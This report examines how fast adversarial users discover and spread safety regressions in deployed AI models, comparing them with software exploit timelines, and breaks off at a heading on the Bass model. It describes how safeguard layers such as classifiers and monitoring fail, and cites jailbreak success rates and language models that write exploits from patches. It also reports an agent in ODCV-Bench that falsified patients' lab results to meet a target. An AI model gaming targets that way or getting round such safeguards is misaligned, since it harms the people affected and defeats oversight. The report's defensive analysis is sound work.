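# How quickly adversarial users discover and spread safety regressions in deployed AI models

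## What is a safety regression, and which delays decide how much harm it does?

A safety regression is a change that leaves an AI model already in public use, or the service around it, less protected against misuse. Some regressions are accidental, as when a developer updates a model to make it better at one thing and weakens its refusals in the process. Others are deliberate, because developers sometimes loosen protections that also block harmless work. Most of the models concerned are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them through a chat app or through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

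Most users never notice when a protection weakens, but adversarial users look for such weaknesses. Some want help that the developer means to refuse, such as with fraud or weapons. Others are hobbyists and researchers who probe models for fun or to study them. Once one of them finds a weakness, word can spread before the developer knows about it, so the harm depends heavily on how quickly users find and share weaknesses and how quickly the developer detects and fixes them.

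### The layers around a deployed model

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, and the large developers use several in layers. The innermost is in the model itself, which the developer trains to refuse certain requests. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data or try to remove dangerous knowledge after training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups these methods under "capability limitation".

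The system prompt is a set of instructions that the service places before every conversation. For example, OpenAI uses it to tell a model operating a computer when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI puts such rules in the system prompt partly because it can update them quickly when it spots a problem, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models launched in July 2026.

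Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic builds its classifiers from specially prompted or fine-tuned Claude models and can run several at once, each to detect one kind of harm. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it generates an answer and can stop the answer partway.

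Other safeguards apply to the user instead of the text. Developers reserve some sensitive capabilities for vetted users and tighten the rules for accounts that look suspicious. GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Developers also ban accounts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

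Monitoring backs up these other layers by checking traffic after the fact. In a May 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic described running slower, more powerful classifiers over past traffic to find attacks that the real-time ones had missed. OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations that would not be visible in any single exchange. Monitoring blocks little by itself, but it is one of the main ways a developer learns that another layer has failed.

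Because the layers overlap, a weakness in one doesn't necessarily expose the whole service. This makes most published tests harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 targets the model without the classifiers that run in production, so the model could score worse even if the product is better protected, or the reverse.

### How a change weakens each layer

A new model version puts all the trained refusals at risk at once, even when the update has nothing to do with safety, because the developer has changed the model itself. Further training on harmless data can weaken refusals, more on some topics than others, according to earlier research cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats the mode in which a released model runs as a separate source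 of safety changes. It compares modes within the same model using Qwen3, a Chinese model whose step-by-step "thinking" users can turn on or off.

Editing the system prompt takes much less work, and the change may be a single sentence telling the model to be franker or to match the user's tone. The edit reaches every user immediately, and a developer can ship it without the weeks of testing that usually precede a new model. This speed makes the system prompt convenient for repairs, but it also lets mistakes reach users just as quickly.

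Classifiers can fail because they aren't running. People can often reach the same model through several routes, such as the public app, the API, contractors' tools and outside testers' accounts, and the protections differ between them. Some of these differences are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Differences can also arise by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a misapplied flag kept Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers off its contractor platforms for eleven months.

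A developer may also loosen a classifier on purpose. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on its model Fable 5 to block far fewer benign requests, and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful ones. The change is a safety regression if the new version lets through some dangerous requests that the old one caught, even if the trade-off was sensible.

New features cause a different kind of regression, in which every older safeguard still works. A service that adds photo editing or web browsing gives users new ways to misuse it, which its existing refusals and classifiers may not cover. Before launching one such tool, Anthropic built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. A company that skips this step ends up with a less protected service.

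### Telling a regression from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks exploit a weakness that has been there since release, not a regression. A developer can often undo a regression by restoring the earlier version or setting, whereas a weakness that was always present needs a new defence. The delay before discovery is measured from the day of the change for a regression, and from the day the model came out for an original weakness.

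The two look much alike from outside. If a model answers a request it refused last week, the service may have changed, or the user may have phrased the request better. The difference may also be chance, because most chat services let the model vary its answers, so a borderline request can be refused on one try and answered on another.

The question is harder to settle because providers update hosted models without changing the address that customers' software sends requests to, and they rarely disclose what got worse, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes. Users also can't always see when safeguards are working. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had at first obscured when Fable 5's safeguards were being applied, a decision for which the company apologised.

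The clean way to separate the cases is to send the same requests to the old and the new version. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, puts this as a simple statistic:

D(t, t+1) = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ]

Here x is a request from a fixed test set, and g_t(x) is the kind of outcome version t gives it, such as an answer or a refusal. D is the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. If 12 of 1,000 requests change from refusal to answer and 8 change the other way, D is 2 percent, and the 12 are the ones to inspect. D doesn't count cases where both versions answer but the new answer is more dangerous. Computing it also requires access to the old version, which a developer normally keeps but an outsider often loses on the day of the update.

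### Four delays

Four delays determine how long a weakness stays open and how many people use it: from release to first discovery, from discovery to wide use, from the first discovery by an abuser to the developer noticing, and from noticing to repair. The third delay is the abusers' head start. It overlaps with the second, so adding up all four would overstate how long the weakness stays open.

An invented case shows how they fit together. A company updates its chat model, and the update weakens refusals on one topic.

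| Day | Event | Delay that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company releases the update | |
| 2 | A user finds the weakness and starts to abuse it; about five people a day use it at first | Release to first discovery: 2 days |
| 9 | A forum post has spread the method, and about 500 people a day now use it | Discovery to wide use: 7 days |
| 12 | A customer's complaint alerts the company | First abuse to noticing (the abusers' head start): 10 days |
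| 15 | The company restores the earlier behaviour | Noticing to repair: 3 days |

If one person's use on one day counts as one unit, the seven quiet days contribute 35 units and the six busy days 3,000. An instant repair on day 12 would still have left 1,535. Had the company noticed on day 4 and still taken three days to make the repair, the total would have been 25. In this example, a fast repair cannot make up for noticing late, because the total depends almost entirely on whether the repair arrives before wide use begins.

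The count is a poor guide where a single user could do enormous damage. In that case, spread matters less and the total time the weakness stays open matters more. Anthropic's May 2025 plan assumed that the most worrying users would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests. If so, a weakness that closes within days gives them little, but one that stays open for months on a little-noticed access route could give them a great deal, even if no forum ever mentions it.

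### Do newer versions lose protection?

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the cleaner comparisons between models. The benchmark, known as ODCV-Bench, now covers models from 2026. It tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, in 40 simulated workplaces where acting honestly means missing a performance target. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model overwrote the lab results of the other 25 patients on file. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only makes the target attractive. Four AI judges scored each run from 0 to 5, with no model judging its own runs, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a violation.

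Li and colleagues tested nine product families on the same scenarios, comparing an older model from 2025 with its successor in each family. The violation rate rose in four families and fell in five, but only two of the changes, both increases, were clearly larger than sampling noise. The rate for xAI's Grok rose 22.8 points (95 percent interval 11.3 to 34.8), from 40.0 percent in version 4.1 to 62.8 percent in version 4.20. The rate for GPT rose 14.9 points (95 percent interval 4.9 to 26.2), from 6.3 percent in version 5.1 to 21.2 percent in version 5.5. The largest fall, 11.8 points for Gemini Pro, could be sampling noise, although the average severity of Gemini's violations did drop measurably.

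ODCV-Bench shows that the innermost layer, the restraint a developer trains into a model, can weaken from one version to the next. It includes no attacker, so it does not measure how well a model resists a user who is trying to break it.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested models' resistance to attack in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who attack systems to test them, wrote 726 adversarial prompts, half text only and half combining text with an image. The researchers sent the same prompts to four models and later to their four successors, and human raters gave the answers 82,256 harm ratings. The attack success rate below is the share of attacks that got a model to produce harmful content.

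| Family | Older model | Newer model | Success rate, older | Success rate, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Claude | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Pixtral (Mistral) | 12B | Large | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | VL Plus | Omni | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The two families with the lowest rates, GPT and Claude, got worse, and the two with the highest got better. GPT and Claude also gave fewer outright refusals, which fits a change in how the developers wanted their models to handle borderline requests at least as well as it fits an accident. The size of the changes is uncertain, because seventeen raters scored the first round and twelve the second, and because the paper's main text gives lower first-round rates for GPT-4o and Claude than the appendix table used here. With the main text's figures, both rates would still rise, and by more.

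However, *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreak success generally fell as models got newer. The study tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 60 malicious questions against 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from the GPT series. OpenAI's figures also show an improvement in its latest generation. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the earlier family.

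Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies defined success. Ford and colleagues counted any harmful content, while Huang and colleagues required a complete, on-topic answer to the original question. A newer model that produces a little more harmful content but gives fewer complete answers would look worse on the first measure and better on the second. The scoring method alone can also change results substantially. Huang and colleagues checked older scoring methods against 330 answers that people had labelled by hand, and the methods' agreement with the human labels ranged from 29 to 81 percent.

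The age of the attacks matters too. Huang and colleagues generated theirs with the help of Llama 2 and GPT-4o mini, both old models by now, and developers have had time to train against published methods. Most of the attacks were already in circulation when the newest target models came out. The falling success rate of these attacks is real progress, but it is little evidence of how well a new model would resist an attack invented specifically for it.

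The two studies also overlap less than they seem to, because Huang and colleagues used only text and did not test Claude. Ford and colleagues also found that GPT improved on text-only prompts, with attack success falling from 0.30 to 0.26. GPT regressed only on prompts with images, where attack success tripled from 0.09 to 0.27. Attack success can also fall over several model generations while rising in one of them. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 was easier to attack than either Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. A comparison of only Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 would have missed that regression.

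Most plausibly, old text attacks tend to become less effective while new model versions introduce new weaknesses in particular areas. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same unevenness on a very small scale. The company replayed past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the last answer. Compared with GPT-5.5, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers, disallowed mental-health answers fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent, and no other category changed significantly. An adversarial user therefore has reason to test each new release in more than one area.

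### Why direct measurements are rare

Comparing how quickly abusers and the developer found a regression requires at least three dates: when the protection weakened, when someone first abused the weakness, and when the developer found out. Developers seldom publish the first date and, if the weakening was accidental, may not know it. The first abuser has every reason to keep the second date secret. The third is in the developer's internal records, and developers tend to publish totals instead, such as Anthropic's 1.45 million bans, which don't show how long any of those accounts had been getting past the protections.

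Most of the available evidence therefore comes from other fields. Data on ordinary software flaws are the closest substitute for real timing data, because security firms record when a flaw became public, when the vendor released a patch and when the first known attack occurred. These data show how quickly attackers act once they know about a flaw. But a jailbreak may take only a paragraph of text, rather than the code usually needed to exploit a software flaw, and a developer can repair a hosted model for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install a patch.

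Studies of the forums and chat groups where people trade jailbreaks can track spread because posts are dated and copying is visible. But the first post may come well after the first discovery, and these studies miss whatever stays private. They also seldom show whether a shared prompt exploits a recent change or a weakness the model has always had.

Tests of newly released models are the best evidence on how soon a discovery is possible, because we know when they started and often when they finished. The testers are skilled and sometimes paid, and they want to report what they find. An ordinary abuser could be slower than these testers, though a large crowd of abusers could be faster.

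Documented incidents are the only source that includes real users, a real regression and a real repair together, but they are also the most selective source. An incident is recorded because somebody noticed it, usually because it was large or embarrassing, and the dates often come from the company at fault. The record does not include weaknesses that a few people used quietly, or that a later update fixed before anyone complained.

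## How quickly are software flaws exploited, including flaws that an update brings back?

Most software flaws that security firms track have a CVE number, an identifier from an industry-wide public catalogue. Researchers often treat the day a flaw's catalogue entry appears as the day of disclosure.

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a flaw's disclosure or patch to the flaw's first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Because a flaw may be in software for years before it is disclosed, time-to-exploit shows how fast attackers act on a known flaw, but it is much weaker evidence of how long a new one goes unnoticed. The handful of flaws that an update brought back are better evidence of that, because the date of the update is on record.

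### The series that fell below zero

The most quoted figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates break-ins. Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation, and takes the mean for the exploited flaws it could date.

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
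| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the figures for 2018–19, 2021–22 and 2023, and Breaker Rolfe (2024) gives the 44-day figure. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the two negative figures. It dates the 63-day average to 2018 alone, but that average covers 2018–19.

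Attacks often begin before a patch exists. Kutscher (2026), in Mandiant's annual report *M-Trends 2026*, infers from the estimate for 2025 that they now routinely do, but a negative mean is weak evidence of this because a few very early attacks can outweigh many later ones.

Suppose that attackers first used ten flaws on these days, counted from each flaw's patch: −90, −20, −10, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 22. The mean is −7 days, the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025, even though attackers first used seven of the ten flaws after the patch. The median is 2.5 days. Without the flaw that attackers first used 90 days before its patch, the mean would be 2.2 days after the patch.

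A slow case can distort the mean just as much in the other direction. If the last of the ten flaws were first attacked after 922 days instead of 22, the mean would rise to 83 days and the median would stay at 2.5. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in real data. Of the 75,807 flaws it studied over six years, 3,164 had public exploit code, meaning a program that uses the flaw. The median time to publication of that code was 2 days, and the mean was 91.

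Those figures describe published code, not attacks. Mandiant found no known attacks on 72 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had at least one public exploit, as reported in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

Mandiant's mean also depends on the mix of flaws. The industry calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch existed, and an n-day if the first attack came after the patch. If s is the share of zero-days, z their average time-to-exploit and n the average for n-days, then

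mean = s × z + (1 − s) × n

The average time to exploitation can fall even if no attacker becomes faster, because it also depends on the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days. Breaker Rolfe reports that this share rose from 62 percent of the exploited flaws Mandiant tracked in 2021–22 to 70 percent in 2023. With invented averages of −30 days for zero-days and 60 days for n-days, that change alone would lower the overall average from 4.2 days to −3 days. The larger share of zero-days could reflect more such attacks, but Help Net Security notes that it could also reflect better detection.

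Mandiant's 2023 average of 5 days excludes 15 extreme cases. Including them would have raised it to 47 days.

However, some of the acceleration is real. Mandiant tracked 41 n-days from 2023, and attackers exploited 12 percent within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024). Only two took longer than six months, whereas at least a quarter had in earlier years. This comparison excludes zero-days, so a change in the mix of zero-days and n-days can't explain the difference.

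### The date of the first attack is usually missing

All these calculations depend on the date of the first attack, which usually only the attackers know. CPO Magazine notes that Mandiant calls its figures conservative because victims and vendors often withhold the date or give only a month or a quarter.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy measured the gap in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, published in November 2026. They work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and they tried to reconstruct the timeline of every exploited flaw in their database using only public records. Nearly all of the 3,758 flaws had some date recorded for their exploitation.

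Most of those dates, 2,401 of them, are only the day a catalogue of exploited flaws listed the flaw. Only 875 flaws had a first-hand observation, nearly always from a honeypot, a decoy machine that security researchers put online to attract attacks. The dates for another 343 came from Telegram messages that a language model had classified. Of all the dates, 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue or the database itself added a backlog of flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed 287 flaws on the day it opened its catalogue in November 2021, and attackers had already been using some flaws in such batches for years.

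Even fewer of the 3,758 flaws had a patch date, only 590 (15.7 percent). No record showed when someone first told the vendor about the flaw, so the software equivalent of the abusers' head start can't be calculated for any of them.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had 366 flaws left after excluding the backlog days and the pairs of dates whose order was unclear. The patch came first in 307 of them and the evidence of exploitation in 59, by a median of 7.6 days. A catalogue listing can lag far behind the first attack, so attackers may well have exploited many of the 307 before they were patched. The result therefore may not conflict with Mandiant's, although it looks like the opposite.

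Such results are sensitive to data errors. In the two researchers' first run, one data feed had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 2,225 of 5,620 dates. When they caught and corrected the error, the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86.

The best direct evidence is much older. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers for traces of attacks that had gone unnoticed at the time. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, the search turned up 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days and a range of 19 days to 30 months. That is a far longer head start than the −7 days in Mandiant's series, although it covers only zero-days and Mandiant's mean also includes n-days. AI developers that keep old conversations could similarly search them for jailbreaks they have just learned about.

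Security firms also use different end points when they measure time to exploitation. Rapid7 (2026) counts to the day a flaw enters CISA's catalogue. It found a median of 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5 the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) gives a mean of 28.5 days from the same data. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a median of 80 days. The code in VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* counts until a flaw enters the firm's own catalogue, which is larger than CISA's.

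| Source | Counts from | Counts to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, in Kutscher | Patch | First known attack | Mean −7 days |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Median 5 days |
| VulnCheck | Publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median 80 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure | Earliest evidence, mostly a catalogue listing | Median 298 days, leaving out 69 flaws exploited before disclosure |

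These figures cover different flaws and different events, so they don't contradict each other. But a person could cite a credible figure to argue that attackers need a week, a few months or most of a year.

### Most flaws never see an attack

Apart from those on exploit code, all the figures so far describe flaws that somebody exploited, which are a small minority. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction v6* found evidence of attacks on 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws published in 2019, or about 2.6 percent. Only 6 percent of those 473 ever affected more than one organisation in a hundred. The institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that 3.7 percent of flaws published since 2017 had been exploited.

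VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the flaws published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. Many of the 495 date from earlier years, so the ratio only approximates the share of published flaws that are exploited. It fell because the number of published flaws grew by 45 percent from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10 percent. The true share is probably higher, because attackers may still exploit some of the new flaws and some attacks go unseen.

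An average over only the exploited flaws greatly overstates how quickly attackers exploit a typical flaw. By VulnCheck's count, 23.4 percent of the newly exploited flaws in early 2026 had evidence of an attack on or before the day of publication. At VulnCheck's rates, about 14 of every 1,000 published flaws are seen in attacks, 3 of them by publication day. The other 986 have no time-to-exploit, so the median over all flaws is undefined.

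Studies that look only at recent flaws also tend to make exploitation look faster than it is, because a flaw published six months ago can't yet have gone two years before being exploited. VulnCheck partly avoids this by counting every flaw with newly reported exploitation, whatever the flaw's age. Of the 495 flaws it counted, 116 had evidence of attacks by the day they were published, and 75 more had it within the following month. But 148 had been public for over a year before exploitation was reported, including 55 that had been public for more than four years.

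VulnCheck's *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) counted 159 flaws that became publicly known as exploited in the first quarter of 2025, and 28.3 percent of them had evidence of exploitation less than a day after publication. The most repeated statistic on this subject, that attackers exploit 28.3 percent of flaws within a day, comes from this report. It has the selection problem, because the percentage covers only flaws known to be exploited. Writers also often credit it to Mandiant, probably because it tends to appear next to Mandiant's averages. AlgeriaTech News, for instance, puts the same-day share at more than a quarter of all vulnerabilities just before giving Mandiant's series. The Hacker News' *159 CVEs Exploited in Q1 2025* (2025) credits VulnCheck correctly and gives the number of flaws, 45.

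The 45 include flaws that attackers were already using when the catalogue entry appeared, so the statistic doesn't show that attackers read an announcement and struck the same day. It also changes as older evidence comes in. VulnCheck first reported 23.6 percent for 2024, and the figure later rose, according to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* (2025). In June 2025 VulnCheck also assigned CVE numbers to at least 32 flaws already under attack. These count as exploited by publication day because they received their numbers after the attacks began.

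The main lesson for AI is that measuring how quickly weaknesses spread requires counting the ones abusers never used. Nobody keeps a catalogue of those, so a list of jailbreaks that spread quickly can't show how quickly the average model weakness spreads, or whether it spreads at all.

### From a patch to an exploit

Anyone can find roughly where a flaw is by comparing the software before and after a patch, because the flaw is usually in or near the lines that changed. An attacker then has to work out what input triggers it. With open-source software, attackers may not need to wait for the update, because the developers make their changes in public.

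The repair for a software flaw is often public long before the flaw is announced. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) compared the dates of public repairs for 26,803 flaws with the dates of their CVE entries. In 97.1 percent of cases the repair came first, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. During that time an attentive attacker could study the repair, while most users had no announcement telling them to update.

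Reading a patch this way used to take skill and patience. Tran and colleagues tested how much of the work a language model can do. Their system gets a repair and the surrounding code, but no description of the flaw. It guesses what was wrong, generates trial exploits, runs them and revises its approach when they fail. They tried it on 190 real flaws in JavaScript packages. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, exploited 19.5 percent of the flaws, and the much newer Qwen3.7-Plus exploited 77.9 percent. With feedback from failed attempts, Qwen reached 85.3 percent. The average cost per flaw ranged from 3 to 25 cents across the setups.

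So most of the improvement came from the newer model, and anyone can get a newer model. But the test covers only five common types of flaw, and Qwen may have seen some of these old flaws in training. The exploits were proofs of concept, which show that a flaw can be exploited but don't break into anyone's system.

*AI-Assisted Exploit Development Time Drops from 125 Days to 12 Hours* (Montalbano, 2026) reports that Cogent Research, a security vendor, analysed 69,159 flaws and concluded that the time to develop an exploit had fallen from 125.3 days in January 2025 to half a day by April 2026. The direction fits the JavaScript results, but the size of the drop is doubtful. If the analysis grouped flaws by publication date, slow exploits for the latest flaws would not have appeared yet, which would lower the average. Much published exploit code also doesn't work. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more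 than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025 and attributed much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of it broken or misleading. A study that counts the first published file as an exploit will record a very short delay even if the file does nothing.

Real attacks have changed less than exploit writing. In the first half of 2026, attackers reached roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as in VulnCheck's comparison figures for 2024 and 2025, though the median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Kutscher also doesn't think AI directly caused the breaches Mandiant investigated in 2025. Writing the exploit may not have been what held most attackers back. They also need a target worth attacking and a way to profit from it, which a model that writes exploits for a few cents doesn't provide. But these counts end in June 2026, and stronger models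 have come out since.

A patch to a hosted AI model is less useful to attackers, because the developer replaces the model for everyone at once. A user who works out what changed has nothing left to attack, unless other companies' models share the weakness. But when a developer publishes a better-protected version of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the old copies stay in circulation and the developer can't recall them.

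The difficulty of an exploit also affects how soon attackers use it. Help Net Security contrasts two flaws from 2023. Attackers quickly exploited a flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once an exploit was public, because the attack was simple and they could automate it. A flaw in Fortinet's network security software also got immediate attention and public exploits, but attacks came much later because attackers had to get past several other protections. A jailbreak that works by pasting in a paragraph of text is much closer to the WordPress case.

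### Three flaws that came back

In software, a regression is something that worked in one version and fails in a later one. A security regression can bring back a flaw that developers had already fixed. Three well-documented cases show how much the search for such flaws can vary.

| Software | First repaired | Brought back | Came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 12.4 (iPhone) | May 2019 | 22 July 2019 | 18 August 2019, in a public jailbreak | 27 days |
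| Safari, CVE-2022-22620 | 2013 | December 2016 | February 2022, after reported attacks | About 5 years |
| OpenSSH, CVE-2024-6387 | 2006 | October 2020, released March 2021 | 1 July 2024, through a security firm's research | 3 years 4 months from release |

Apple's iOS 12.4 update brought back a flaw that iOS 12.3 had repaired. Ned Williamson of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, had reported the flaw, which made it possible to jailbreak an iPhone, or remove Apple's limits on what software it can run. Hobbyists have jailbroken iPhones since the first model. Twenty-seven days after the update, a developer known as Pwn20wnd released the first public jailbreak in years that worked on fully updated iPhones. Apple restored the repair on 26 August, eight days after the jailbreak came out.

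The Safari flaw went through a longer cycle. Maddie Stone, also of Project Zero, traced it through the history of the browser's code. The developers had fully fixed it in 2013, but a large reorganisation of the code in late 2016 undid the fix. Apple patched it again on 10 February 2022, after a report that attackers might already be using it. Defenders took about five years to notice that the flaw had returned, but attackers may have found it much sooner, since it is unknown when they started using it.

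OpenSSH is the program most administrators use to log in to servers over the internet. In 2020 its developers accidentally removed a safeguard that had blocked a flaw from 2006, and the change reached users in a new version in March 2021. The security firm Qualys found the problem and announced it the day the repaired version came out. No attacks were known before then, though Qualys counted more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the internet.

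People most likely found the flaw in iOS 12.4 quickly because jailbreak developers already had a working exploit for older iPhone software, and checking a new version took little more than running it again. Their users wanted a jailbreak for the latest version, so developers had good reason to check every release and to announce when the exploit worked.

People had far fewer clues to the other two flaws. Anyone looking for the OpenSSH flaw first had to suspect that a repair from 2006 had disappeared. Even then, a casual test would probably have missed it, because the attack depends on precise timing. In Qualys's tests, getting the timing right took about 10,000 attempts on average, and a complete break-in took six to eight hours. In the Safari case, the code around the flaw had changed so much that spotting the connection to 2013 took careful reading. Whoever attacked Safari users also had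 good reason to keep quiet, since publicity would have led Apple to repair the flaw.

The age of the original repair may have mattered too. Apple's iOS repair was only ten weeks old when an update undid it, so people still remembered the exploit. The Safari repair was more than three years old when it was undone, and the OpenSSH repair was fourteen years old. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of age from that of a ready-made exploit, especially since all three are on record because they became famous.

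An AI model that starts answering old jailbreaks again after an update is much like iOS 12.4. Users have collections of attacks that were published or gathered before the model came out, and trying one takes seconds. The developer can run the same collection before release, which makes this the easiest kind of regression to prevent. A classifier that stops running on a little-used access route, as Anthropic's did on its contractor platforms, is more like the OpenSSH flaw, because outsiders have no particular reason to look there.

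## How does an attack spread from its first finder to many users?

How an attack spreads depends on whether its finder wants to keep it secret and how much work it takes other people to copy it. The best measurements come from two large studies of software attacks. Both counted the computers or companies that attacks reached, not the attackers, so they are an imperfect guide to how many people pick up a jailbreak.

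### Few victims before disclosure, many after

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) also measured how widely attackers used the 18 flaws that they had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The data came from the security firm Symantec, which had recorded the program files downloaded by 11 million of its customers' computers since February 2008. The researchers started with publicly known flaws, listed the malicious files that Symantec had since linked to each one, and searched the download records for the earliest copy of each file. A copy from before the flaw's disclosure meant that attackers had used the flaw in secret.

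Eleven of the 18 flaws were not previously known to be zero-days. The flaws stayed secret for a median of about eight months, but the true periods may be longer because the records didn't go back far enough to show when some attacks began.

Most of these attacks hardly spread during that time. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached 102 or fewer of the 11 million computers, and attacks on the median flaw reached 14. Attacks on the other three reached about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, exploited the two flaws with the widest reach.

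After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting them also rose steeply. Attackers often repackage the same file to avoid detection, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this alone could explain such a large increase in files. They thought it more likely that other malware writers had copied exploits that already worked.

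The figure of 100,000 probably overstates the growth, because the counting method changed at disclosure from downloads of malicious files to detections by anti-virus software. Anti-virus firms usually learn to recognise an attack only after the flaw becomes public, so attacks became easier to detect just as they became more common. Some attackers also hurry to use an exploit before it stops working. In 2011, attackers sent the file used against the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw's disclosure.

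Money helps explain the long quiet period. An exploit for an unknown flaw could sell for up to $250,000, and some buyers paid in instalments that continued only while the flaw remained unpatched. A fraudster with a working jailbreak has a similar reason to keep it secret, while a hobbyist who wants credit has a reason to post it.

### How the form of disclosure changes the spread

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure of a software flaw, in which the finder tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the finder first tells the software's maker or a security firm. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 companies, according to their article for LSE Business Review.

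In a seminar summary of the study, Bhattacharya writes that the alerts date from 2006 and 2007 and that the researchers matched them to a public database of flaws. One of their statistical models estimated the chance that a company not yet attacked through a given flaw would be attacked through it on a particular day.

Attacks spread faster and reached more of the companies under full disclosure, and the daily risk of a first attack was higher. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both forms of disclosure, because attacks that started sooner also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham think this is because full disclosure also leads defenders to act sooner, and attackers move on when an attack stops working. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found slightly fewer attacks under full disclosure, so the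 evidence that attacks spread sooner is stronger than the evidence about their total number.

This is consistent with the enormous increase that Bilge and Dumitras measured, because they compared each flaw before and after it became public, whereas Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws that became public in different ways. Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison is also observational. Finders chose which form of disclosure to use, and the flaws they announced to everyone may have differed from the others in ways the database doesn't record.

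Full disclosure made the most difference when many other flaws were being disclosed. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may concentrate on periods when defenders are overloaded. If so, a sudden increase in disclosures should be dangerous. A partial test came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*) found that these companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies, which had no access.

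The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month of disclosure, which was 1.4 percent before the launch, fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese companies. So publishing more flaws doesn't automatically lead attackers to exploit more of them. But Mosk counted exploited flaws rather than attacks per flaw, so attacks using those few flaws could still have spread faster than before.

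### The Bass model

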